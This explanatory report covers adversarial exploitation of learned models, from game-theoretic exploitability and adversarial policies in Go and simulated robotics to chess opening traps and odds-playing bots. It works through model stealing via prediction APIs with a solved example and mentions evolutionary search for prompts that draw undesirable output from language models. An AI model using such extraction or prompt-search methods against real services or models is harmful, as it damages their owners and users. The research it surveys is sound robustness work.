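# Adversarial exploitation of learned models: how opponents choose the cases a victim handles worst

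## What does it mean to exploit a learned model?

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data or practice rather than from rules somebody wrote down. Game-playing programs use learned models to judge positions, dealers use them to price goods, and trading firms use them to forecast prices. These models are often right, but their mistakes tend to cluster in particular kinds of situation, usually ones that were rare or absent in training. Exploiting a learned model means finding those situations and repeatedly creating them to profit from the errors.

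In this report, the victim is the agent or model whose errors someone is exploiting. It may still be the best player in the world at its game. The opponent is the agent that chooses situations in order to profit from those errors. A weak case is a situation in which the victim's model is wrong enough to worsen the victim's results. The victim model is the opponent's representation of how the victim will act, as distinct from the victim's own model of the game or the market. It may be a working copy of the victim, an imitation built from its past moves, or a rule of thumb such as "it always takes the free pawn".

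David Manheim named and defined this behaviour in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018; journal version 2019), which classifies the ways an automated system can damage its own results because other agents are acting around it. In "adversarial optimization", the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system they share. The opponent can use its model of the victim to "intentionally select for cases where the victim's model performs poorly", or for cases in which the victim's behaviour serves the opponent's goal.

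Manheim gives examples from chess and financial markets. A chess engine may learn which openings a particular rival plays worst, and then choose them. In markets, sophisticated traders buy or sell to start a price move, other participants mistake it for a real trend and join in, and the first traders profit from the price changes that follow. This is usually called momentum ignition. The price really did move, so the victims have accurate data but misinterpret it. Both examples are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiments. An earlier forum draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, stated that chess engines "will" choose such openings, but the published version uses "may".

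Two of Manheim's other categories need no hostile party. In accidental steering, the combined actions of several agents push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash anyway. The remaining two are borderline cases of exploiting a learned model. In "input spoofing and filtering", the opponent manufactures false evidence or hides true evidence. In "goal co-option", it gains control of the machinery the victim runs on and alters the victim's goals, data or outputs. Adversarial optimization and spoofing can differ only slightly in markets. Manheim counts luring a victim with a price move as adversarial optimization if genuine trades set off the move, and as illegal spoofing if the trader uses orders that are quickly cancelled.

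### Why average accuracy does not protect the victim

Suppose a buyer uses a model to value second-hand goods. The model's estimate is correct on average for 90% of items and too high by 10 for the other 10%. The buyer always pays 2 less than the estimate to leave a margin.

If items arrive at random, a correctly valued item earns the buyer 2 and an overvalued one loses it 8. The average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 per item, which is a sound business. Now a seller works out which items the model overvalues and offers nothing else, and the buyer loses 8 on every purchase. For the mixtures in between, let q be the share of offers that the model overvalues. The buyer's average result is then

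2(1 − q) − 8q = 2 − 10q

and the profit is gone at q = 0.2. So the seller does not need a perfect eye, or control over everything the buyer sees. It only has to raise the overvalued share from one offer in ten to one in five.

An accuracy figure is an average over cases, weighted by how often each case appeared in the test. If p(x) is the frequency of case x and r(x) is the victim's result in that case, the test measures the sum of p(x)r(x). The opponent leaves the model unchanged but replaces p with frequencies of its own choosing, so the limit on the damage is the worst r(x) it can bring about. Better average accuracy may not change that limit. If the buyer improved its model until it overvalued only 1% of items, still by 10, its average profit on random items would rise from 1 to 1.9, but it would still lose 8 per item to the selective seller. The seller would have to look through ten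 times as many items to find ones to sell.

Ordinary testing does not reveal this. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark is "not an adaptive counterparty", since it does not respond when the system improves or plan against the system's habits. Matches against a fixed set of test opponents have a similar defect. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but remain exploitable themselves.

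*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compared two programs for *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game built for AI competitions. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, picks its moves straight from a neural network, while the other program looks ahead before each turn. They were about even head to head, with the look-ahead program winning 50.5% of games. Rubin then froze each program and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, and the one trained against the look-ahead program won 61.9%. Ordinary playing strength probably accounts for some of this gap, because the look-ahead program had access to its opponent's list of cards in the second test, and in separate matches that information raised its score against ByteRL to about 60%. But it is unlikely to account for all 28 points. *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška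 and Schmid, 2024) had already shown that ByteRL was highly exploitable in this game, although the same system had beaten a top-ten Chinese player of the commercial card game *Hearthstone*.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory offers a measure of how much a victim could lose. The measure is clearest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses. Examples include chess, two-player poker, and the sale of second-hand goods if each item is worth the same to both parties.

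A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and it may include random choices. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against one fixed strategy of the other side. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average result each side can guarantee itself however well the other plays. An equilibrium strategy guarantees this result, but it may not earn the most against a weak player.

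Exploitability is the distance between that guarantee and what the victim's actual strategy would get against a best response. In the form that Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, gives for a single strategy,

exploitability(s) = v − min over t of u(s, t)

where s is the victim's strategy, t ranges over everything the opponent could play, u(s, t) is the victim's average result and v is the value of the game to the victim. Because the game is zero-sum, this is also the amount by which a best response earns more than the opponent's own equilibrium value. It is zero exactly when s is an equilibrium strategy. For a pair of strategies, usage varies: Ganzfried takes the larger of the two players' figures, while *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for research on games, takes their average.

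In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium strategy plays each sign a third of the time. If a victim plays rock half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every round. Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25 per round, which is the victim's exploitability. The equilibrium strategy would average exactly 0 against the same victim, so it is safe but gains nothing from the victim's bias toward rock.

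In large games nobody can calculate a victim's exploitability exactly, because finding a best response means going through every branch of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the calculation barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points, compared with about 10^170 in Go. Researchers instead freeze the victim and train an opponent against it. The frozen victim is part of the opponent's environment, so only the opponent is learning, and standard reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) can be used. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

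Training an agent does not necessarily make it less exploitable. Timbers and colleagues used a standard method to train an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. The trained agent's exploitability, summed over both seats, was 4.78, compared with 4.74 for an agent that moved at random.

The measure can also give a strong player and a weak one the same score. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable. They therefore also consider how hard the victim is to exploit, for instance how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

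Manheim's more basic objection, in the forum post *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, is that game theory assumes rational players who know each other's objectives, whereas real agents rely on simplified models of one another. A commenter replied that the assumptions are not so bad in simple settings where a good model exists. Exploitability is useful on either view because it measures what a perfectly informed opponent could win. A real opponent with an imperfect model of the victim can expect to win less.

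### Self-play, and why people expected it to remove weaknesses

Many of the strongest game programs learned through self-play, in which an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. The program plays a batch of games, adjusts its neural network based on the results, and uses the improved network for both sides in the next batch. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. It also notes that programs with the same design learned chess and shogi from scratch and defeated ones built on decades of hand-made rules.

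Variety seems to be part of the benefit. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that agents learning the card game by playing against their current selves did better than agents trained only against one fixed rule-based program, even when tested against that program. The paper suggests that the fixed program kept driving games into the same few parts of the game, so agents trained against it saw too little of the rest.

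Wang and colleagues give several reasons to hope that self-play would leave few weak cases. Image classifiers become somewhat harder to fool when their training includes images designed to fool them, and in self-play the program faces an adversary in every game. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which by definition no one can exploit. The program should also have met any easily found weakness during training and learned to avoid it. Some researchers had also argued that in games like Go, skill comes closer to a single ranking as players improve, so a stronger program should beat a weaker one.

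Real training can fall short of this in several ways. The proofs concern idealised procedures, and a neural network trained on a finite budget may not behave like them. In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play can go in circles. A version that favours rock loses to a successor that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, which loses to one that favours rock. Each version beats the one before it, but none is harder to exploit than the first. Self-play also limits practice to situations the copies bring about, so if neither copy tries an unusual plan, neither practises answering it. Manheim adds that self-play can even strengthen errors in the program's model, because the feedback comes from games played using the same faulty model.

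Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested whether simulated robots trained through self-play were robust to opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as much experience as the victims' original training. This blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner failed to cross the line in 86% of games, against 47% with a normal blocker. The blocker could affect the runner's inputs only by moving its own body. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning because the sight of it led the runner into mistakes, not because it was good at blocking.

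Other games have produced similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that human players could beat competitively trained *Street Fighter* agents fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. Wang and colleagues beat a superhuman Go program with opponents that lose to human amateurs. As a sign of exploitation, they look for a cycle in which the opponent beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the opponent. If the opponent were simply better at the game than the victim, we would expect it to beat the ordinary player too.

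## What must the opponent know, and how does it find the weak cases?

The seller in the second-hand example needed to know what the buyer's model would pay for each item and what the item was really worth. Opponents in other settings likewise need to predict what the victim will do and how much that action will harm it. In a game, the opponent can find out the harm by playing on and seeing who wins under the rules. In a market, nobody announces the true value at the time of the trade, so an opponent with a perfect copy of a pricing model still cannot tell the good prices from the bad ones unless it can estimate the value better than the model does.

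Most of the research deals with predicting the victim, and the difficulty of that depends on how much access the opponent has.

### Levels of access

An opponent that can see all of the victim's weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts, can run an exact copy of the victim as often as it likes. It can also calculate how a small change in the situation would shift the victim's choice, and use this to search for a mistake instead of trying situations one at a time. None of the methods below requires full access to the weights.

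With gray-box access, the opponent can run the victim on any input but cannot see its weights. This lets the opponent look ahead by checking how the victim would reply in positions that have not come up yet. Some victims return a probability for every possible action, and others return only the action they choose. Timbers and colleagues point out that in the second case the opponent can run the victim on the same input many times and estimate the probabilities from the returned actions.

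An opponent that can only observe the victim's behaviour has to play against it or study its past games. It learns only about situations that arose in those games, and it cannot rewind a game to try a different move. Gleave and colleagues needed only games against a simulated runner to train a blocker to confuse it.

An opponent with no access to the victim can practise on a substitute, such as a program trained by the same method or a model fitted to other people's behaviour. However, the victim may not share the substitute's weak cases.

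How much a bad worst-case result matters also depends on how much access opponents have to the agent. Timbers and colleagues suggest that if opponents have little chance to probe it, its owner can reasonably give more weight to ordinary head-to-head results.

### Copying the victim by querying it

Some companies sell a model's predictions without releasing the model. Customers send inputs over the internet and pay for each answer. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a customer could use these answers to build a working copy of the model, and they did so with models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

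Their simplest attack solves equations. Many classifiers turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a confidence p between 0 and 1. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the rule is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The customer chose the inputs and the service returned p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknowns w₁, w₂ and b. Suppose the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return confidences of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.27. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are then 0, about 1 and about −1, which gives b = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. After three queries the customer can predict every answer the model will give. Recovering a model of this kind with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

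Tramèr and colleagues found that returning only the verdict, such as "accept" or "reject", without the confidence makes copying less effective but does not stop it. The customer can still choose inputs based on earlier answers and train its own model on the verdicts. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that this takes up to 100 times as many queries.

Researchers have since copied much more complicated systems. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a paper on model stealing, cites work that copied image-translation models, services built on the language model BERT, and agents trained by reinforcement learning. To copy a large network, an attacker usually trains a second network to give the same answers rather than trying to recover the original's weights.

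A copy of the victim is useful mainly because the opponent can search it for weak cases in private. The real service charges for each query, and its operators may notice a large number of strange ones. The opponent still has to try the weak cases on the real victim, because the copy may behave differently from the victim in exactly those cases.

### Training a best response against a frozen victim

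Reinforcement learning against a frozen victim can work from observed games alone. Timbers and colleagues use gray-box access to add look-ahead. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, runs a number of simulated continuations before each of the opponent's moves:

1. If the game has hidden information, the program draws a possibility for it. In poker it deals the victim an imagined hand, using Bayes' rule to favour hands with which the victim would have bet as it did. In Go nothing is hidden and this step drops out.
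2. The program plays forward from there. On its own turns it prefers moves that did well in earlier simulations or that it has hardly tried. On the victim's turns it runs the victim's policy and plays the resulting move.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the final result, and the program credits that estimate to the moves that led there.
4. After the last simulation the program picks a move, favouring those it explored most. The outcomes of finished games then serve to train the network.

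An ordinary chess or Go program assumes at the second step that the other side plays as well as it does. ISMCTS-BR uses the actual victim at that step, so it will enter positions that the victim mishandles, even if they would be hopeless against a good player. Wang and colleagues used a related search against the Go program KataGo.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on several small games where they could calculate the exact best response. Against approximate equilibrium strategies, it collected between 95% and almost 100% of what a perfect opponent would have won. They then trained two Go victims with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go. The victims' networks learned to value positions in different ways. The stronger victim beat the other in about 77% of their games but was easier to exploit. The trained opponent won roughly 40% of games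 against it and 20% against the weaker victim.

Those figures were far too low. The researchers restarted the training against a victim limited to one visit per move, where a visit is a position the program examines in its search. They raised the limit in stages to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and the opponent kept what it had learned at each stage. Its win rate rose to around 90%. The full-strength victim had not changed, so the first attempts had missed most of its weakness. The earlier ranking of the two victims is also less secure, because it came from opponents that were far from the best possible.

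In poker, too, the result depended heavily on how the opponent searched. ISMCTS-BR won 1.26 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of the strong program Slumbot (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). An older method with hand-written poker rules had won 0.5 to 0.8 big blinds per hand against the original program, and about 4 when researchers barred the method from raising in the first two betting rounds.

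The method takes a lot of computing power, about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips per experiment. To save time, the opponent's look-ahead in Go ran only the victim's neural network, which proposes moves without searching. The real victim examined 800 positions before each move, so the opponent often planned against replies the victim would not have chosen. It still reached a 90% win rate, because it trained in games against the real victim and so learned which plans worked.

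### Imitating the victim from observed play

In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) build a model of the victim from games alone. They train this model, the imitator, alongside the opponent. They also train a second network to distinguish the imitator's moves from the victim's, and train the imitator to make the two indistinguishable. The opponent receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input.

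The opponent and the imitator have to learn together because the victim's behaviour depends on what it faces. As the opponent changes its play, it creates new situations, and an imitator trained on the old ones has little data for predicting how the victim will respond. Early in training there are also few games to learn from. One version of the method therefore trains the imitator to reduce the opponent's reward as well as to predict the victim. The opponent then practises with forecasts of a slightly tougher player than the real victim.

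Bui and colleagues tested this in four contests between simulated robots, with 1,000 rounds for each result. In sumo between humanoids, the standard opponent won 7% of rounds, Gleave and colleagues' method won 22%, the best earlier method won 36%, and the opponent with an imitator won 73%. In the runner-and-blocker game, the opponent with an imitator did no better than the best earlier method, winning 67% of rounds compared with 68%. In sumo between ant-like robots, all the exploiting methods led mostly to draws. The version with the tougher imitator won only 3% of those rounds, compared with 39% for the standard opponent, but it won or drew 80%.

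The researchers then hid the victim from the trained opponents. In humanoid sumo, the opponent that still received forecasts won 69% of rounds, compared with 1% for the best earlier method. This suggests the forecasts carried useful information about the victim. However, the opponent was not completely blind, because the imitator made the forecasts from the state of the game.

All this assumes that the victim keeps to one policy. Bui and colleagues prove a limit on the damage if the opponent trains with a victim that differs slightly from the true one. Let ε be the largest divergence, over all situations, between the two victims' action probabilities. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.) Let Y* be the best result the opponent can reach against the true victim, and Y(ε) the best it can reach against the least favourable victim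 within that distance. Then

|Y(ε) − Y*| ≤ C√ε, with C = γ√(2 ln 2) · M / (1 − γ)²

where M is the largest difference between the two sides' rewards in a single step and γ, a number just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The theorem compares the best attainable results against two victims. If the opponent trains on one and then plays the other without retraining, the same reasoning has to be used twice, and the possible loss is up to 2C√ε.

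So a small change in the victim cannot cause a sudden collapse, but the guarantee is weak in long games. With the common setting γ = 0.99, C is about 11,700M, while the opponent's total result lies between −100M and 100M. The bound on Y(ε) is therefore informative only when ε is below about 0.0003, meaning the victim is almost identical to the one in training.

Bui and colleagues illustrate the danger with rock-paper-scissors. An opponent that trains against a victim who always plays rock learns to play paper and wins every round. If the victim switches to scissors, the opponent loses every round. Less extreme errors may do no harm. Paper wins more often than it loses as long as the victim plays rock more often than scissors, so the opponent can be badly wrong about both frequencies and still benefit.

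### Searching for many different weak cases

Reinforcement learning tends to produce an opponent with one way of winning. To collect a broad range of a victim's mistakes, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. The method searches for starting situations in which the victim does worse than some other player would have, and it does not train an opponent.

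The victim was TiZero, a program that learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days on a large computing cluster. MADRID begins by placing the ball and 20 outfield players at random. From that arrangement, a reference team plays a short match against TiZero, and TiZero also plays against itself. A team gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, and 0 if there is no goal. MADRID estimates TiZero's regret, meaning how much worse it did than it could have done, by taking the reference team's result and subtracting TiZero's result when playing the same side. It averages this estimate over four repetitions.

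It then files the arrangement by which of 160 cells of the pitch the ball is in and which of 51 reference teams played. These teams were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs supplied with the game. Each of the 8,160 combinations of cell and team has a slot, which keeps only the arrangement with the highest regret so far. MADRID picks a stored arrangement, shifts the players and the ball slightly, tests the result and repeats. Because a new arrangement can replace only the one in its own slot, a severe weakness in one slot doesn't displace the weaknesses found in others.

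TiZero did better than the reference teams on random arrangements. But on the arrangements MADRID produced, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero about 90% of the time. The reference team scored in about 70% of these short matches, which lasted 128 time steps rather than the 3,000 of a full game. Bad situations occurred all over the pitch. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, ignored better-placed teammates, and sometimes scored own goals under no pressure. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block rather than tackle, and a slow-moving attacker could walk past three of them.

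These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the football simulator is partly random and a search that keeps the highest of many four-match averages will keep some lucky ones. The method can also miss mistakes that every reference team shares, which is a real possibility because 48 of the 51 teams are earlier versions of the victim.

MADRID can place the players anywhere, but an opponent in a real match also has to get the game into that position against resistance. Some of the findings are easier to use than others, since any team can slow down when it has the ball, but an arrangement that leads TiZero to score an own goal may never come up. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also uses evolutionary search to find varied prompts that draw undesirable output from language models. These are easier to use because a user can simply type them.

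### Practising on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained opponents to steer people's choices. Reinforcement learning needs far more rounds than volunteers can play, so the opponents trained against a model of human players. The researchers recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier rounds, to predict each next choice. They then froze the network and trained an opponent against it. Finally, they tested the opponent on people who had supplied none of the data. As each person played, the network processed their actual choices and gave the opponent a running summary of their history.

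In the first task, people repeatedly choose between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right, and see whether the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the opponent sets whether each side would give a reward if chosen. Its goal is to make the person favour one side, which is fixed in advance. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it cannot succeed just by assigning more rewards to that side.

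The researchers fitted the network to 484 people and tested the opponent on 157 others. Those 157 chose the target side 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. In simulations, the opponent assigned the target side's rewards when the person was likely to choose that side. It assigned the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one, so most of those rewards went unseen.

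The opponent had steered the network itself 76.4% of the time, so about three-quarters of its effect above 50% carried over from this substitute to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the data. The network had also learned from ordinary reward schedules, while the opponent used unusual ones. In a parallel test the victim was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. The opponent trained on a network fitted to 1,000 simulated learners. This substitute was close enough to the real algorithm that the opponent steered the two almost equally often, 73.8% of the time for the network and 73.4% for the algorithm.

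The framework also worked in two other tasks: a test of whether people can hold back a response, and a repeated investment game in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. For the investment game, the researchers trained one opponent to maximise its own earnings and another to bring about a fair split, so the technique does not require a hostile aim. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since tested language models on the choice task and the investment game.

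*Attractor Inversion* examines what the steering changes in a network with only four internal units, small enough to inspect. In the two-square task, the significant shifts are in the preference the model would settle on if a choice repeatedly went unrewarded. Two versions of the paper differ on whether the rest of the decision process also shifts.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the opponent needs | Cost | If the victim model is wrong |
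|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by queries | Answers to inputs of its choice | From n + 1 queries for a simple model to 100 times more without confidences | The error stays hidden until the opponent meets the real victim |
| Best response with look-ahead | A frozen victim that it can run in any position | About 132 specialised chips per experiment | Planning gets worse, but games against the real victim correct it |
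| Imitation | Many games against a frozen victim | One graphics processor and tens of millions of steps of play | Forecasts mislead, but further games correct them while the victim stays fixed |
| MADRID | A simulator that can start the victim anywhere, and other players for comparison | Many short matches, with no new agent to train | It runs the victim itself, but the weak case may be luck or out of reach |
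| Substitute for the victim | Records of similar agents | Training in simulation | Some of the gain disappears, as when steering fell from 76.4% to 70% |

The resource figures come from different tasks and are only a rough guide. It matters more whether the opponent can test its plans on the real victim before anything is at stake. If it can, a crude model of the victim is enough, as the Go result shows. Otherwise, the opponent has to rely on its model in unusual situations, where the model had the least training data.

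## How do chess players and programs steer opponents into positions they play badly?

Chess players prepare for particular opponents by studying their past games. The opening is the easiest part to prepare, because every game starts from the same position and most players tend to repeat their own replies to the same moves. A player who knows an opponent's usual replies can work out beforehand which positions they lead to.

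Programs are often more predictable than people. Most play their first moves from an opening book, a database of early positions with one or more moves for each. After perhaps ten moves, the game reaches a position that isn't in the book, and the program starts to calculate. Given the same position and the same thinking time, many programs will choose the same move again, so a mistake made once is likely to recur.

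### Books built to beat one program

In the 1990s, buyers of chess programs paid attention to a rating list from the SSDF, a Swedish association that played the programs against each other. In *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* (1996), Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, accused a competitor of preparing for this list. He wrote that the editor of MChess 5's opening book picked a line, watched how Rebel, Genius or another rival played it, and added the winning continuation to the book when the rival made a mistake. In one of these lines, Genius castled into an attack on move 11. MChess had its moves stored up to move 19, by which time it could announce a forced checkmate.

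Schröder ran matches on two identical computers, with two hours for 40 moves. MChess beat Genius, the top program on the list, by 7.5–2.5. It beat Rebel 13–1 and Hiarcs 19–0. Many of the games were duplicates, which Schröder kept because the SSDF kept them too. In the Hiarcs match, there were only nine different combinations of move number and evaluation when MChess left its opening book, and six of the 19 wins look like the same game. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the two programs would do in varied positions, but it shows how reliably MChess could reach its prepared lines.

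Schröder had a product to sell, but Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs, compared two results from the SSDF's own games. MChess 5 beat Hiarcs 3 by 16.5–3.5 but lost 6.5–13.5 to Hiarcs 4, which had a larger and quite different opening book. That is a swing of 396 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%. Uniacke thought Hiarcs 4 was stronger than Hiarcs 3, but by much less than that. Most of the remaining difference probably came from the new book, which took games away from MChess 5's prepared lines.

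How much this distorted the rating list is less clear. MChess's developer had argued that preparation mattered only somewhat, because a rating was based on hundreds of games against at least 20 opponents. Schröder put the value of preparation at 100 points or more, and Uniacke counted at least seven 20-game matches that the prepared lines had affected.

### Programs that remember which lines lost

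People used the same method against Crafty, a program that played over 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers. Hyatt (1999), who wrote Crafty, describes players who found a weak line in its opening book, tried it until they won, and then replayed the winning game many times. He used to remove such lines by hand. Later he had Crafty adjust its choice of openings based on its results, a technique programmers call book learning.

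The chess program Crafty learns to avoid opening lines that go badly for it, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Book Learning*. After a loss, it stops playing the last book move of that game and becomes less likely to enter the line. It also records its evaluations for the first ten moves after leaving the book. If they start well and then fall, Crafty has probably taken a pawn it should have left alone, and it lowers the line's rating even if it goes on to win.

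Book learning can also find positions an opponent plays badly. RomiChess stores winning lines, whichever side played them, and can replay them for up to 90 moves per side as long as the results stay good. Even a program that only plays its losing lines less often will gradually narrow its book to lines that work against its current opponent, which may worsen its results against others.

Chris Whittington, another programmer in the 1996 discussion, had played his program CST against MChess with learning switched on for both, and neither program could rely on a fixed trap for long. CST would lose to a prepared line, change its opening book, find a way out and win five or six games in a row, until MChess found an answer or stopped playing the opening.

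### Closed positions against early engines

A prepared line works against one program, or a few similar ones. Against chess engines in general, human players aimed for closed positions, in which locked pawns keep the pieces apart and plans take many moves to carry out. They tried to avoid open tactical fights, where the engines rarely made mistakes. The engines of the 1990s searched a certain number of moves ahead and scored the positions they reached, largely by counting material. A threat that took longer to develop did not affect the engine's choice of move, a weakness called the horizon effect.

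Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games of his 2002 match against Deep Fritz by playing quietly for a long-term advantage. In the sixth game he sacrificed a piece to attack. Engines play their best when defending against such attacks, and Kramnik lost. The match ended 4–4.

The opponent also has to be able to play the positions it aims for well. In his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings to take the computer out of its library of prepared opening moves. This backfired, and he lost the match. He wrote afterwards that the approach did not suit his own style.

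Some closed positions still mislead the strongest engines. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish evaluated its position as almost certainly winning. Its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen and closed the board so that Stockfish's remaining pieces had no way in. McShane says humans can readily recognize such a position as a fortress, but Stockfish could not. The game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

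### Engines that start without a piece

Engines are now so much stronger than people that games between them with equal material are rarely interesting. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, has bots on the website Lichess that start with a piece missing. A bot that starts without a knight, rook or queen should lose to correct play, so it can win only by finding positions in which people make mistakes.

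An ordinary engine is not well suited to steering opponents into positions they play badly. It evaluates moves as if the opponent's replies will be as good as its own, so when it is a knight down, it rates all its options as bad. In 2023 Leela Chess Zero added a setting called contempt. The engine's neural network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, and contempt adjusts these for an opponent of a different strength.

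The best position for a chess bot to aim for can depend on its opponent. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bot that is a knight down can choose between a quiet endgame and a complicated middlegame. Against an equal, it might draw 20% of the endgames and lose the rest, for an average of 0.10 points. It might win 3% and draw 4% of the middlegames, for 0.05, so it should choose the endgame. Against a much weaker player, it might draw 40% of the endgames, for 0.20 points, but win 40% and draw 10% of the middlegames, for 0.45, so it should choose the middlegame.

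*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the next step, which was to train the network further on knight-odds games between the version with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. The imitator stood in for the human victims. The resulting bot beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

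### Search-contempt

The bots still got worse at odds chess when they searched beyond a certain point. The standard search picks moves for both sides in the same way, preferring those that have done well so far or that the network favours and the search has seldom tried. With more visits, it finds better replies for the human, until no trap seems worth setting and the bot plays much like an ordinary engine. The operators had to limit the bots to about 800 visits per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

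The bots received a major upgrade in February 2025. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, explains the new search, which treats the two sides differently. The bot's own moves follow the usual rule throughout. In positions where the human is to move, the search follows the usual rule only for the first N visits, and then stops improving the human's replies. From then on it picks each reply a at random with probability

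P(a) = n(a) / N

where n(a) is the number of those first N visits that went to a. If N is 5 and the search tried the natural reply four times and a better one once, the imagined human will play the natural reply 80% of the time from then on, even if further search shows that it loses. The frozen replies are the bot's victim model, a player who looks at each position only briefly.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

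| Visits per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that the victim model matters, because the two versions searched equally hard and differed mainly in the replies they expected. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against humans online.

The method can also lead the bot to play bad moves. In a game the program played against itself with N set to 5, White could have kept the position level with a rook move but pushed a pawn instead. The network rated the new position as about equal, but it was lost for White (−0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1). Five visits were too few to reveal how good Black's replies were. Such gambles are riskier for a player in a level position than for a bot that starts without its queen, which has little to lose.

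Players disagree about how much of the bots' success comes from trickery. In the discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one participant argued that the bots play the trickiest move rather than the strongest and avoid exchanging pieces, which would probably work less well against engines. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who tunes the bots, replied that the side with less material is right to avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He expected the bots' advantage over normal engines in odds chess to be smaller against traditional engines than against human-like ones, but still clear. He also said that human-imitating bots score about as well against these bots as humans of the same strength do, which suggests that the imitations were good substitutes for humans in training.

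### Results, and why thinking time matters

The table gives the main results since the retraining. In a 3+2 time control, each player gets three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

| Human side | Bot starts without | Time | Bot's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 |
| Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 |
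| World top-50 grandmasters, from February 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 |

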